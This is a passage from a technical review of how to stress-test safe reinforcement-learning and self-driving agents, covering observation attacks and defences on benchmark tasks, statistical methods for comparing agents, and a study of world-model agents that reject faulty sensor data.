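The reward-maximising attack was stealthy on four tasks, where it kept or raised reward, but it cut reward by a third on Car-Circle and by 83% on Drone-Circle. A perfect reward maximiser could never lower reward, because it could always leave the readings unchanged, so the search must have missed the maximum on those two tasks. The cost-maximising search also missed its maximum on three tasks, where the reward-maximising attack reached a clearly higher cost. A tester should run both attacks and report the higher cost as the best available estimate of the worst case.

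Attacks borrowed from ordinary reinforcement learning can make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent that has stopped making progress often stays away from danger. When Liu and colleagues attacked agents by minimising their reward, costs stayed below 1.2 on all four tasks they tried. Another standard attack, which changes the agent's actions as much as possible, cut the reward on Car-Run to 500.7 and left the cost at 0.04.

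Other training algorithms had the same weakness. On Car-Circle, the cost-maximising attack raised the cost of CVPO, an algorithm that doesn't use policy gradients, from 0.02 to 98.0. It raised FOCOPS's cost from zero to 31.3.

### Training on the attacks

Liu and colleagues proposed adversarial training as a defence. In each round, the agent acts on perturbed readings, and PPO-Lag updates it from the resulting reward and cost. The program then updates the critics and recalculates the attack against the new agent. The attack radius starts small and increases gradually, because a strong early attack could stop the agent from learning the task.

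In theory, an agent that stays within the limit under the exact cost-maximising perturbation also does so under every other perturbation in the ball. The next table compares four training methods. Each cell gives the clean reward, then the higher of the average costs under the two attacks.

| Task | No defence | Trained with random noise | Trained with cost-maximising errors | Trained with reward-maximising errors |
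|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184.1 | 557 / 183.9 | 506 / 0.0 | 498 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79.0 | 343 / 33.3 | 263 / 13.5 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 120.7 | 698 / 81.0 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89.2 | 430 / 95.2 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 24.1 | 729 / 23.3 | 310 / 11.2 | 358 / 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 80.6 | 140 / 54.5 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

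Training with random noise barely protected Car-Run agents against worst-case errors, although it cut their cost under random noise from 16.7 to 1.0. Training with reward-maximising errors worked best overall, but it reduced the agents' clean reward by 11% to 49%. Some of their extra safety may come from slower or more cautious behaviour. Comparing them with an ordinary agent trained to the same clean reward, for example with a tighter speed limit, would separate this effect from robustness to observation errors.

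Training with observation errors doesn't always reduce clean reward. On Car-Circle, a FOCOPS agent trained with reward-maximising errors had a clean reward of 306, against 304 for the undefended version, and its highest cost under the two attacks was 1.6, against 48.9.

The theoretical guarantee did not hold in practice. On Drone-Circle, agents trained against the cost-maximising attack had a cost of 0.9 under that attack but 11.2 under the reward-maximising one. An exact cost maximiser would have produced a cost of at least 11.2. A defended agent therefore needs testing with attacks it did not train on, and with new critics trained against the finished agent.

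### Errors linked over time

The adversary in these tests can push a reading up at one step and down at the next. Many real errors change more slowly. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of wind, which rarely blows hard from one direction and then from the opposite one a moment later. They keep the usual limit on each error $p_t$ and add a limit on how much it can change between steps:

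$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar{\epsilon}.$$

With $\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon/5$, their usual setting, an error takes at least ten steps to move from one extreme to the other. If $\bar{\epsilon}$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, the second limit has no effect, because two errors in the ball are never more than $2\epsilon$ apart.

Linking the errors across time steps restricts the adversary, so it can't make the true worst case any worse. It can still make an attack stronger in practice, because the search has fewer possibilities to cover and errors that keep pushing the agent in one direction are hard to correct. The simplest linked error is a constant offset.

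In February 2026, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, brought linked errors to constrained reinforcement learning. They let the limit on change grow during the attack:

$$\bar{\epsilon}_t = \bar{\epsilon}_{t-1} + \alpha \lVert p_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

This limit never shrinks, and it can grow until it no longer links consecutive errors. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit starts at 0.01 and $\alpha = 0.1$. If every error has the full size of 0.05, the limit grows by 0.005 per step and reaches $2\epsilon$ after 18 steps. From then on, each error can be anywhere in the ball, regardless of the previous one. The fixed limit of Liang and colleagues is a better choice for a tester who wants errors to stay linked.

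The TCRL defence has two parts. It trains a network to estimate the cost of the worst action that an altered reading could trigger at each future step, and it holds that estimate under the cost limit instead of the ordinary expected cost. To find which actions are possible, it calculates bounds on the agent's output for all readings in the ball, so it doesn't have to run an attack. (The paper's definition takes the maximum over those actions, but its training formula has a minimum, so anyone who reimplements the method should check this.)

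The other part constrains the reward so that rewards at nearby steps are not strongly correlated and the spread of recent rewards does not change abruptly. Xu and colleagues intend these two constraints to stop an attacker from learning the pattern of rewards.

They tested ball and car robots on Bullet-Safety-Gym's Run and Circle tasks, with ten seeds and 50 episodes per result. Their linked attack is designed to raise cost and lower reward at the same time. Each cell gives the average cost under the ordinary cost-maximising attack, then under the linked attack.

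| Task | No defence | Trained with cost-maximising errors | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 76.4 / 75.4 | 8.6 / 25.3 | 15.6 / 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 10.6 / 241.5 | 4.6 / 29.3 | 6.6 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 25.6 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 2.8 | 7.6 / 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 282.0 / 30.8 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.2 |

Each defence did best against the kind of attack it was designed for. TCRL had a large advantage under linked errors with the ball robots, but the differences with the cars were too small to matter. The paper's headline claim is that TCRL reduces cost by up to 190 times, based on a cost of 0.18 on Car-Run against 34.5 for an agent trained with random noise. The difference between these costs is ordinary, and the ratio is large because 0.18 is so close to zero.

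The linked attack was meant to lower TCRL's rewards, but they rose on all four tasks, for example from 760 to 900 on Car-Run. Xu and colleagues attribute this to TCRL's cautious behaviour, which reduces reward in clean conditions but helps under attack. The attack may instead have been weak against this agent, which is a reason for caution. The attacker also relies on the same kind of worst-case cost network as the defence, so an independently built attack would be a better test.

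In TCRL, the worst-case cost estimate seems to provide the safety, while the reward constraints mainly preserve reward. Removing the cost estimate raised the cost under linked errors from 1.6 to 27.6 on Ball-Run and from 0.2 to 20.5 on Car-Run. Removing the reward constraints lowered the agents' reward, but also reduced their cost to zero on Ball-Circle and Car-Run.

### Attacking an agent with hidden internals

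The attacks so far need the agent's weights or critics, which a company may keep secret. Another study from February 2026, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, needed only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the same task. The attacker uses them to build three models:

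- a danger score, which is low for situations in the recordings and high for those that the attacker's own trainee agent gets into;
- a stand-in for the hidden agent, which is the trainee after it has learned to avoid high danger scores;
- a prediction model, which estimates the next observation from the current one and an action.

At each step, the attacker looks for an error that would make the stand-in agent take an action whose predicted result is dangerous. It then feeds the same error to the real agent, and the attack works if the two agents react similarly.

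Fan and colleagues attacked four PPO-Lag agents from Liu and colleagues' released code and one agent in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. They tested each agent at three attack radii, with 50 episodes per radius. At the largest radius shown, average cost rose from 1.1 to 124.8 on Car-Circle, from 0.1 to 256.6 on Car-Run, from zero to 256.1 on Drone-Run, and from 0.2 to 54.8 on Drone-Circle. The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of agent and radius. In seven of those 12, it also beat the cost-maximising and reward-maximising attacks, which had access to the agent's critics. Recordings from a different agent on the same task worked about as well, so keeping an agent's own recordings private gives little protection.

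In MetaDrive, cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9, while reward fell by only 4%, from 256.5 to 246.7. A reward monitor would miss this violation, but the violation is mild because cost there comes only from driving faster than 10 km/h and episodes can last 1,001 steps. On Drone-Run, reward rose as the errors grew but stayed at least 15% below its clean level of 1,137, a gap that a monitor could detect.

On Drone-Circle, total cost was a misleading measure of safety. As the radius grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.09 to 0.26, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Total cost fell at the larger radii because the drone had less time to incur it. Early endings may also explain why Liu and colleagues measured modest costs on Drone-Circle while reward collapsed. A test report should therefore include cost per step and the share of episodes that end early. *CORE-RL*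 (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents with random noise, counts an episode as failed if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its cost budget, so an early crash can't pass as safe behaviour.

### Which defences helped

Fan and colleagues then attacked the defended agents that Liu and colleagues had released. Some of these agents had been trained adversarially and others with KL regularisation, which penalises an agent for choosing different actions on clean and altered readings and so in effect lowers $L$ in the bound. The table gives average cost at a radius of 0.10.

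| Defence | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise in training | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial training, cost-maximising | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial training, reward-maximising | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| KL regularisation, standard | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| KL regularisation, cost-maximising | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| KL regularisation, reward-maximising | 31.3 | 13.8 | failed to learn the task |

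KL regularisation helped on every task. Adversarial training helped on some and appeared to make Drone-Run worse, though that harm is doubtful. At this radius, random noise alone gave the undefended Drone-Run agent a cost of 128.8, about twice the 65.6 in the table. The attack was therefore too weak to show how fragile that agent was, and 65.6 is a poor baseline for judging the defended agents.

Liu and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that adversarial training works better than KL regularisation. In their tests, Car-Circle agents with the cost-maximising form of KL regularisation had an average cost of 91 under the cost-maximising attack, at half the radius Fan and colleagues used. The two studies used different attacks, and Fan and colleagues tested one agent per defence, while Liu and colleagues averaged results over five. Fan and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained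 agents with errors two to four times larger than the training radii that Liu and colleagues list. A fair comparison would test several agents of each kind against the same attacks, first at their training radius and then at larger ones.

KL regularisation also reduced clean reward, to 553 on Drone-Run compared with 1,137 for the undefended agent. Altering the recordings before release was an unreliable defence. It usually weakened the attack on Drone-Circle but made it up to 25 times more harmful on Drone-Run.

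A simpler protection is to stay further below the safety threshold. On Car-Run, FOCOPS agents drove more slowly than the PPO-Lag agent and earned 7% to 15% less reward. They had no cost at radii up to 0.10, even when the attack used their own gradients. At 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the PPO-Lag agent.

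## Comparing agents and judging whether a difference is real

Suppose an agent's success rate on Bench2Drive falls from 70% to 62% when a tester adds noise to its camera images. The noise may have caused the drop, or the agent may have had worse luck with traffic. To tell the two apart, the tester needs to know which routes had different outcomes and how much results vary between runs with the same settings.

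### What a simulator can and can't replay

In a simulator, the tester can run the same route twice with the same random seed and change only the camera noise, whereas no two drives on a real road meet the same traffic. Fail2Drive's route pairs similarly change only one thing in the scene. The tester can also have a pedestrian step in front of the car a hundred times without anyone getting hurt. Because the simulator gives the exact position of every object, the tester can measure whether the car missed the pedestrian by 3 m or by 10 cm.

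Repeated runs of the same CARLA scenario can give different results. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran TransFuser++ ten times on each of 128 short scenarios in CARLA 0.9.10.1, changing nothing between runs. In 40 scenarios (31%), the infraction counts differed from run to run. At one four-way stop, the car sometimes got through safely, sometimes hit another car and sometimes deadlocked with it. The team suspects that tiny rounding differences in the vehicles' positions grew into different encounters. In another scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions.

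The 31% overstates the problem for success rates, because a run with one collision and a run with two are both failures. It may also be lower in newer releases, which are supposed to have more repeatable traffic. But collisions with vehicles were the least repeatable infraction, and they matter a lot in most robustness tests. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios, with ten runs each, before the main experiment, which would take at least 25 hours at five minutes a run.

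LEAD's *FAQ*, from an open-source CARLA driving project, reports that the same agent's driving score on a whole benchmark varies between runs by roughly 1 to 2 points on Bench2Drive and 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2. A 4-point drop in a single run would therefore be worth following up on Bench2Drive, but on Longest6 v2 it would be within the usual variation.

Even in a perfectly repeatable simulator, two runs soon diverge if noise is added to one of them. If the noise makes the car brake half a second early, the car reaches the next junction half a second late and may hit a lorry that it would otherwise have missed. The noise did cause that crash, but a slightly different delay might have had no effect. One pair of runs is therefore weak evidence about how noise affects driving on a route, and a comparison needs results from many routes.

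### An 8-point drop on 220 routes

In the opening example, the agent succeeds on 154 of 220 clean routes and on 136 with noise, a drop of 8.2 percentage points. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, with success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ on $n$ routes each, the 95% interval for the drop would be

$$(p_0 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}} = 8.2 \pm 8.8 \text{ points}.$$

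The interval includes zero, so on this calculation the drop could be chance. But the calculation ignores the fact that the agent drove the same routes both times. Suppose the results match up like this:

| | Success with noise | Failure with noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Success on the clean run** | 130 | 24 |
| **Failure on the clean run** | 6 | 60 |

The 190 routes with the same result both times contain no evidence of a change in either direction. If noise had no effect on the success rate, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to change for the better or the worse, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for that. With $b$ routes turning to failure and $c$ turning to success,

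$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(24-6)^2}{24+6} = 10.8.$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in a thousand tests if there were no real difference. The paired 95% confidence interval for the drop is 8.2 ± 4.8 points.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-$p$ version of the test, whose false-alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5% in the 9,595 situations checked. It advises against the traditional exact version, which misses too many real differences. In this example, mid-$p$ gives a probability of 0.0009.

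The totals alone aren't enough to judge whether the difference is real. If 60 routes had changed from success to failure and 42 from failure to success, the agent would still have gone from 154 successes to 136, but the chi-square would be only 3.2. Readers can't run the test if a paper publishes only the two success rates.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives a formula for how much pairing helps. If the two sets of results have a similar spread and a correlation of $\rho$, pairing is worth as much as multiplying the number of runs by

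$$\frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.71, so 220 paired routes give about the same precision as 760 independent ones per condition. Sharma's test used an economic simulator, in which most of the correlations between runs with the same seed were above 0.9. In CARLA, much of the correlation probably comes from the routes, because a hard route is hard with or without noise. Pairing by route therefore still helps when the replay isn't exact. It would reduce precision if the correlation were negative, but that seems unlikely here.

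The paired result can look more certain than it is when related routes fail together. If noise hides traffic cones, for example, all five of Bench2Drive's routes for a roadworks scenario may fail, but the test counts them as five separate pieces of evidence. A tester can account for this by drawing 44 scenario types at random with replacement, recalculating the drop, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the drop that allows for related failures. The same method works for driving scores, which aren't simply success or failure.

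If the agent drives each of 220 routes three times, the tester should average the three results for each route before comparing agents. Counting the 660 runs as separate routes would make the confidence interval too narrow.

### What zero failures proves

If an agent completes all 220 routes, its true failure rate on such routes could still be about 1.4%. At that rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is

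$$(1-p)^{220} \approx 0.05,$$

so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one. For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of routes gives nearly the same answer. Ten successes on Dev10 are compatible with a failure rate of 26%, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 routes without a failure. None of these figures applies to kinds of traffic or faults that the routes don't contain.

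### How many agents to train

To support a claim about a training method, such as "training with noise makes agents more robust", researchers need to test several agents trained from different random seeds, because results from one trained agent support claims only about that agent, however many routes it drives.

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, trained each of three driving agents three times and evaluated each copy three times in CARLA towns the agents had not seen. TransFuser averaged a driving score of 39, but the scores of its three copies had a standard deviation of 9 points. TransFuser++ averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 6, and TCP averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 5. With only three copies of each agent, the 12-point lead of TransFuser++ over TCP has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 13 points. The lead is probably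 real, since TransFuser++ also beat TCP by 21 points on Longest6, but a smaller lead would have been very hard to confirm.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number in advance. A standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, when copies vary by a standard deviation $\sigma$, is

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

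copies of each agent. If $\sigma$ is 6 points, detecting a 6-point difference takes about 16 copies and detecting a 3-point difference takes 63. Few research groups can train a large driving agent 16 times. They can still compare the copies they have, as long as they don't present the result as a fact about the training methods.

Small robots take much less compute to train, so testers can run the extra seeds that reinforcement learning needs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO training runs failed. At that rate, a tester who trained three agents would have a 34% chance of seeing no failures, and one who trained five would have a 17% chance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that five training runs are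 almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few if the results are very skewed.

The usual error bars don't show this spread. A confidence interval for the average narrows as more agents are trained, even if a third of them keep failing. Tanaka and Mahmood found that even the range of one standard deviation either side of the average excluded all the failed pendulum agents. Another popular summary, the interquartile mean, averages only the middle half of the results. On the pendulum task it would leave out 25 of the 30 failures in every 100 trainings, which makes it a poor choice for a safety test. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With only a handful of agents, plotting every result is simpler and shows the full spread.

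### Four ways to measure a loss

Once the tester is confident that agents lose performance, the tester can compare their losses in several ways, which can disagree about which agent lost more. In the Fail2Drive results of Gerstenecker and colleagues, UniAD's success rate fell by 8.7 percentage points and HiP-AD's by 14.0, but UniAD lost a larger share of its starting rate (24.0% against 19.8%).

With several severities, there are more ways to disagree. Here are invented success rates for two agents under the same kind of noise:

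| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (%) | 90 | 88 | 85 | 81 | 72 | 30 |
| Agent B (%) | 70 | 68 | 65 | 62 | 58 | 52 |

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop at severity 3 | 9 points | 8 points | B |
| Relative drop at severity 3 | 10.0% | 11.4% | A |
| Area under the severity curve, divided by its width | 77.2% | 62.8% | A |
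| Worst case | 30% | 52% | B |

The absolute drop is the easiest to understand, but it makes weak agents look more robust than they are. The relative drop partly corrects for this, but it becomes erratic when the clean score is close to zero.

The area under the curve uses all the results, but here it is larger for A mostly because A starts 20 points higher. Dividing each area by the agent's clean score reverses the order, with 86% for A and 90% for B. The area also treats the step from severity 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although those numbers are only labels. If the tester knows how often each severity occurs on the road, an average weighted by those frequencies is more useful.

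The worst case is the only one of the four measures that shows A's collapse at severity 5, but it depends heavily on the highest severity tested. If the test had ended at severity 4, A would have done better on this measure too. The lowest of many measured scores is also usually too low, because random error helps determine which score is lowest. If 25 conditions all had the same true success rate and each measurement had an independent standard error of 3 points, the lowest score would typically be about 6 points too low. The tester should rerun the worst condition with new seeds and report the second result.

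No single number can replace the curve, so researchers should name their main summary measure before testing and report all the scores.

### A strong agent that loses a lot

Agent A loses 60 points at severity 5 and agent B loses only 18. Which is better depends on how often severity 5 occurs. If a share $q$ of trips has noise that bad and the rest have none, A has the higher overall success rate when

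$$90(1-q) + 30q > 70(1-q) + 52q,$$

which is true for any $q$ below 48%. For a car that rarely meets such noise, A is the better driver despite its large drop.

That calculation treats all failures alike. If A hits pedestrians at severity 5 while B stops at the roadside, a much smaller $q$ should rule A out. A could still be the better choice if a separate check reliably detects severe noise and stops the car, but then the tester has to test that check too.

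A small drop in score is much weaker evidence of robustness when the agent is weak, especially if its score is close to that of a program that ignores its sensors. The tester can compare the agents on only the routes that both complete without noise, which excludes routes the weaker agent already failed. Some of those clean successes will have been lucky, so the tester should use one set of clean runs to choose the routes and another as the baseline for measuring the drop.

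Whether A really loses more than B needs its own test. Suppose A's drop is 8 ± 5 points and B's is 4 ± 5. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between the drops is 4 ± 7 points. That could easily be chance, so these results don't establish that A is less robust, even though only A's interval excludes zero. The right calculation is to subtract B's loss from A's on each route and compute a confidence interval for the average difference.

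### Errors that spoil a comparison

**Tuning on the test.** If a developer tries 20 settings of a defence and reports the one that scores best under the tested noise, some of its lead is luck. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out that one setting would come out ahead even if all were equally good, and that trying more settings raises the best score further. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several seeds and evaluating on separate ones. A robustness test should also use new routes and severities, as Tao and colleagues did, and preferably some new types of fault. The competing agents need the same tuning effort, or the comparison will partly measure differences in that effort.

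Unequal training data can change an agent's score more than many perturbations do. In the experiment by Jaeger and colleagues, TransFuser++ scored 70 in towns it had not trained in and 90 when its training included them. Training on the test noise can give an agent a similar advantage.

Testers sometimes save time by taking the clean score from a published paper and running only the perturbed test themselves. The difference between the two scores then also reflects any changes in simulator, routes and scoring. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) warns against comparing scores from Leaderboards 1.0 and 2.0, and even scores labelled "Bench2Drive" differ in whether they include the penalty for slow driving. Wang and colleagues note that the same agent scores systematically higher without the penalty. Using different scoring rules for the clean and perturbed runs could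 therefore hide a real drop or create a false one.

Saying that an agent is "more robust to fog than to noise" requires fog and noise of matched severity, and giving both the same level number doesn't ensure this. The tester can match them by the share of the image they damage or by how much they lower a reference agent's score, and should say which method they used.

Testing five types of noise at five severities gives 25 comparisons. If a tester checks each at the 5% level, one or two will look significant on average even if noise has no effect. It's better to choose one main comparison in advance and treat the other results as tentative until new runs confirm them.

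According to LEAD, roughly one in ten attempts to start CARLA may fail. A run that never started is missing data and needs to be rerun. If a script records it as a score of zero, it counts a simulator failure against the agent.

### What a report must state

- The versions of the simulator, benchmark, routes and scoring rules, and any changes to them. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also ask for a second score, with the controller's steering override switched off, wherever the default controller was in use.
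- Each agent's exact weights, sensors, training towns and previous exposure to the tested faults.
- For each perturbation, its type, numerical severity, share of steps affected, persistence and affected sensors, and the point in the processing where it enters.
- Which routes, seeds and perturbations the developers used for tuning, and how many settings they tried.
- The number of trained copies, routes and runs per route, with the seeds, and the number of crashed runs and what happened to them.
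- Clean and perturbed scores from the same set-up, for every agent and severity.
- How much the clean score varies when nothing changes.
- The number of routes that turned to failure and to success, with a paired interval for the drop and another for any claimed difference between agents.
- Infractions by type and runs that ended in a standstill for cars; for robots, reward, average cost, the cost limit and the results of the worst episodes.
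- The score of a simple program that ignores its sensors.
- The result of every run, in a file that others can download.

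## A worked study that uses both simulators

In November 2025, Zollicoffer and colleagues at Georgia Tech used both CARLA and Safety Gymnasium to test whether an agent can detect bad sensor data by itself and stop using it. Their agents predict what they are about to observe and treat a large gap between prediction and observation as a sign of a fault. The method worked in most of their tests, but some details of the set-up probably make it look more effective than it would be on a real car.

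### How DreamerV3 measures surprise

The driving and robot agents in the study use DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on short sequences that the model generates. At each step $t$, the world model has a memory $h_t$ of what has happened and a description $z_t$ of the present. It first predicts $z_t$ from the memory alone. When the observation $x_t$ arrives, it infers $z_t$ again from both the memory and the observation. The policy chooses its action based on $h_t$ and $z_t$, without direct access to the sensor data.

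A single bad frame distorts $z_t$, which feeds into the memory for the next step, so the error can still affect the agent's actions after the sensor has recovered.

Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the inferred state and the predicted one:

$$S_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big] = \sum_z q(z)\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

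Here $p$ is the prediction and $q$ is the inference. Suppose $z$ had only three possible values:

| | Clear road | Car ahead | Blocked lane | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Inferred from a clean frame | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Inferred from a frame with glare | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.97 |

For the frame with glare, the sum is

$$0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.80} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.15} + 0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.05} = -0.21 - 0.04 + 2.22 = 1.97.$$

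Zollicoffer and colleagues found that surprise rose with the strength of the noise in both simulators, although they show this only in a plot. But a real lorry pulling across the lane could produce the same surprise values as the glare.

Whether surprising data comes from a fault or a real event matters more here than in the team's previous work. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) used world models to detect sudden changes in how an environment looks or behaves, which is useful in either case. In the newer study, the agent discards the surprising data, which is right only if a fault caused it.

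### Dropping the sensors that raise surprise

For agents with several sensors, the method works like this at every step:

1. Blank out all the sensors except one, infer the state from that one and record the surprise. Repeat this for each sensor.
2. Rank the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Go back to the full set and blank out the most surprising sensor, then the second as well, and so on, recording the surprise each time.
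4. Act on whichever inferred state had the lowest surprise.

Suppose the surprise is 4.0 for the camera alone, 1.2 for the LiDAR and 0.9 for a bird's-eye view. With the camera blanked out, the other two together give 0.7. That is the lowest value, so the agent ignores the camera for this step.

With six sensors, the short search takes 12 inferences, while trying every combination would take 63. In CARLA, the short search usually scored about as well as the full one.

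Because blank inputs would also surprise an ordinary world model, Zollicoffer and colleagues blanked out a random number of sensors at each training step, always leaving at least one intact. The agents learned more slowly at first but ended with similar or slightly higher scores on six tasks.

The text describes dropping sensors when surprise is abnormally high, but the printed algorithm has no threshold. The algorithm also never scores the full set of sensors, so it drops at least one even when all work. Unless the user limits how many sensors it can drop, it ends by scoring a completely blank input, which training never included. Anyone who reimplements the method should compare their version with the code the team released.

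A deeper problem is that choosing the lowest surprise favours sensors that provide little new information, because surprise measures how much an observation changes the model's prediction. One of the study's CARLA inputs is a bird's-eye view that shows only the planned route. If a pedestrian steps into the road, surprise should rise for the camera and the LiDAR but not for the route view. The rule could then select the route view, and the agent could drive on. The sensor-failure tests do not measure how often this happens.

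### Rejecting frames from a single sensor

An agent with one sensor has no other sensor to switch to, so it sometimes has to act on its own prediction. The rejection score is the average absolute difference between the frame and the world model's reconstruction of it. The threshold is five standard deviations above the average difference in normal driving. If that average were 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the threshold would be 0.040.

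A frame below the threshold goes straight to the agent. For any other frame, the world model reconstructs a cleaned copy from the frame and its memory, then checks that copy. If the copy passes, the agent uses it. If not, the agent rejects the frame and acts on the state the model predicted. When a frame passes after a run of rejections, the model resets its memory to match the new observation, because its predictions may have drifted from the real scene.

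The rejection score uses a blank memory, so it measures whether an image looks normal rather than whether the model predicted it, which makes it a safer signal than surprise. A clear image of a lorry crossing the road should pass if the model saw enough lorries in training, but an image of an unfamiliar animal might be rejected. A frozen frame would pass because it still looks normal, even though it is out of date.

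While the agent rejects frames, it drives on predictions alone. At 5 metres per second and ten frames a second, it travels 5 m this way during ten rejections in a row, and its predictions can't include a pedestrian who steps out during that second. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related danger in which a robot's internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle and the model then predicts a clear path. They argue that accurate predictions are not enough to show that an agent is safe. Zollicoffer and colleagues see the frame-rejection method as a way to keep the internal state usable while a separate rule makes the car pull over, a more cautious aim than driving on normally.

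### The design

| | Several sensors, CARLA | Several sensors, Safety Gymnasium | One sensor, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Stop sign, right turn, four-lane road | Point Goal 1, Point Button 1, Car Goal 1 | The same three as for several sensors |
| Perturbations | Gaussian noise, glare, jitter, delay | Gaussian noise, glare, jitter, occlusion | Gaussian noise, glare, jitter, occlusion, colour-channel shift |
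| What varied | Number of failed sensors, from 0 to 5 | Type of noise | Share of frames affected, and intensity |
| Other agents | Ordinary DreamerV3; DreamerV3 trained with Gaussian noise; a masked encoder | The same | Ordinary DreamerV3; a median filter; HRSSM |

The masked encoder also trains with missing sensors but has no rule for selecting which to ignore, so it is a good control for the selection rule. HRSSM is a version of the world model designed to keep noise out of its internal state. "Glare" here whitens the whole frame, a much cruder fault than a bright spot.

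Each data point covers 15,000 steps, and all the tests are closed-loop. The CARLA tasks match those in CarDreamer, a platform for training world-model agents, and the study uses CarDreamer's recommended settings. At the default time step in CarDreamer's *Tasks and Configurations*, 15,000 steps are 25 minutes of driving.

The CARLA scores are training rewards, not driving scores. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *CarDreamer*, give the basic reward per step as

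$$r = \alpha v_{\parallel} - \beta v_{\perp} - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{collision}},$$

where $v_{\parallel}$ is the speed towards the goal, $v_{\perp}$ is the speed at right angles to it, and the last term penalises collisions. Some tasks add further terms, such as rewards for reaching points along the route. A reward above 250 roughly indicates a completed turn on the platform's hardest right-turn task, but there is no such guide for the four-lane road. Because Zollicoffer and colleagues do not report collisions or completed routes, a lower reward could mean that the car crashed, left its lane or simply slowed down.

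The study reports the intensity of each fault as a level but omits the corresponding noise values and the number of agents trained for each method. Repeating the test would therefore require the released code.

### Results with several sensors

The main results exist only as plots. In CARLA, the ordinary agent's reward often fell to around zero or below as more sensors failed. Agents that selected their sensors lost much less reward, especially under glare and jitter. Without training on Gaussian noise, they also handled it about as well as the agent that had. In Safety Gymnasium, the sensor-selecting agents generally kept the highest rewards under noise.

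The comparison with the masked encoder is the most informative because both agents had practised with missing sensors. The agent that could choose which sensors to ignore did better, which is good evidence that surprise helps an agent find a faulty sensor when another one still works.

Delay lowered every agent's reward, although the agents with sensor selection still scored above zero. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute the decline to the break in continuity between frames. Another likely reason is that a late frame looks normal, so it causes little surprise until something changes. Trying every combination of sensors did not prevent the decline, which suggests that the problem is the surprise signal rather than the search over sensors.

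### Results with one sensor

Frame rejection had the highest rewards on the four-lane road for all the noise types tested. The study again shows these results in plots, but it gives numbers for some alternative designs. One experiment on the four-lane road tested two other rules for rejecting frames, one based on surprise and the other on an image classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise. The table gives average reward.

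| Rule and share of frames affected | Gaussian noise | Colour shift | Jitter | Glare | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
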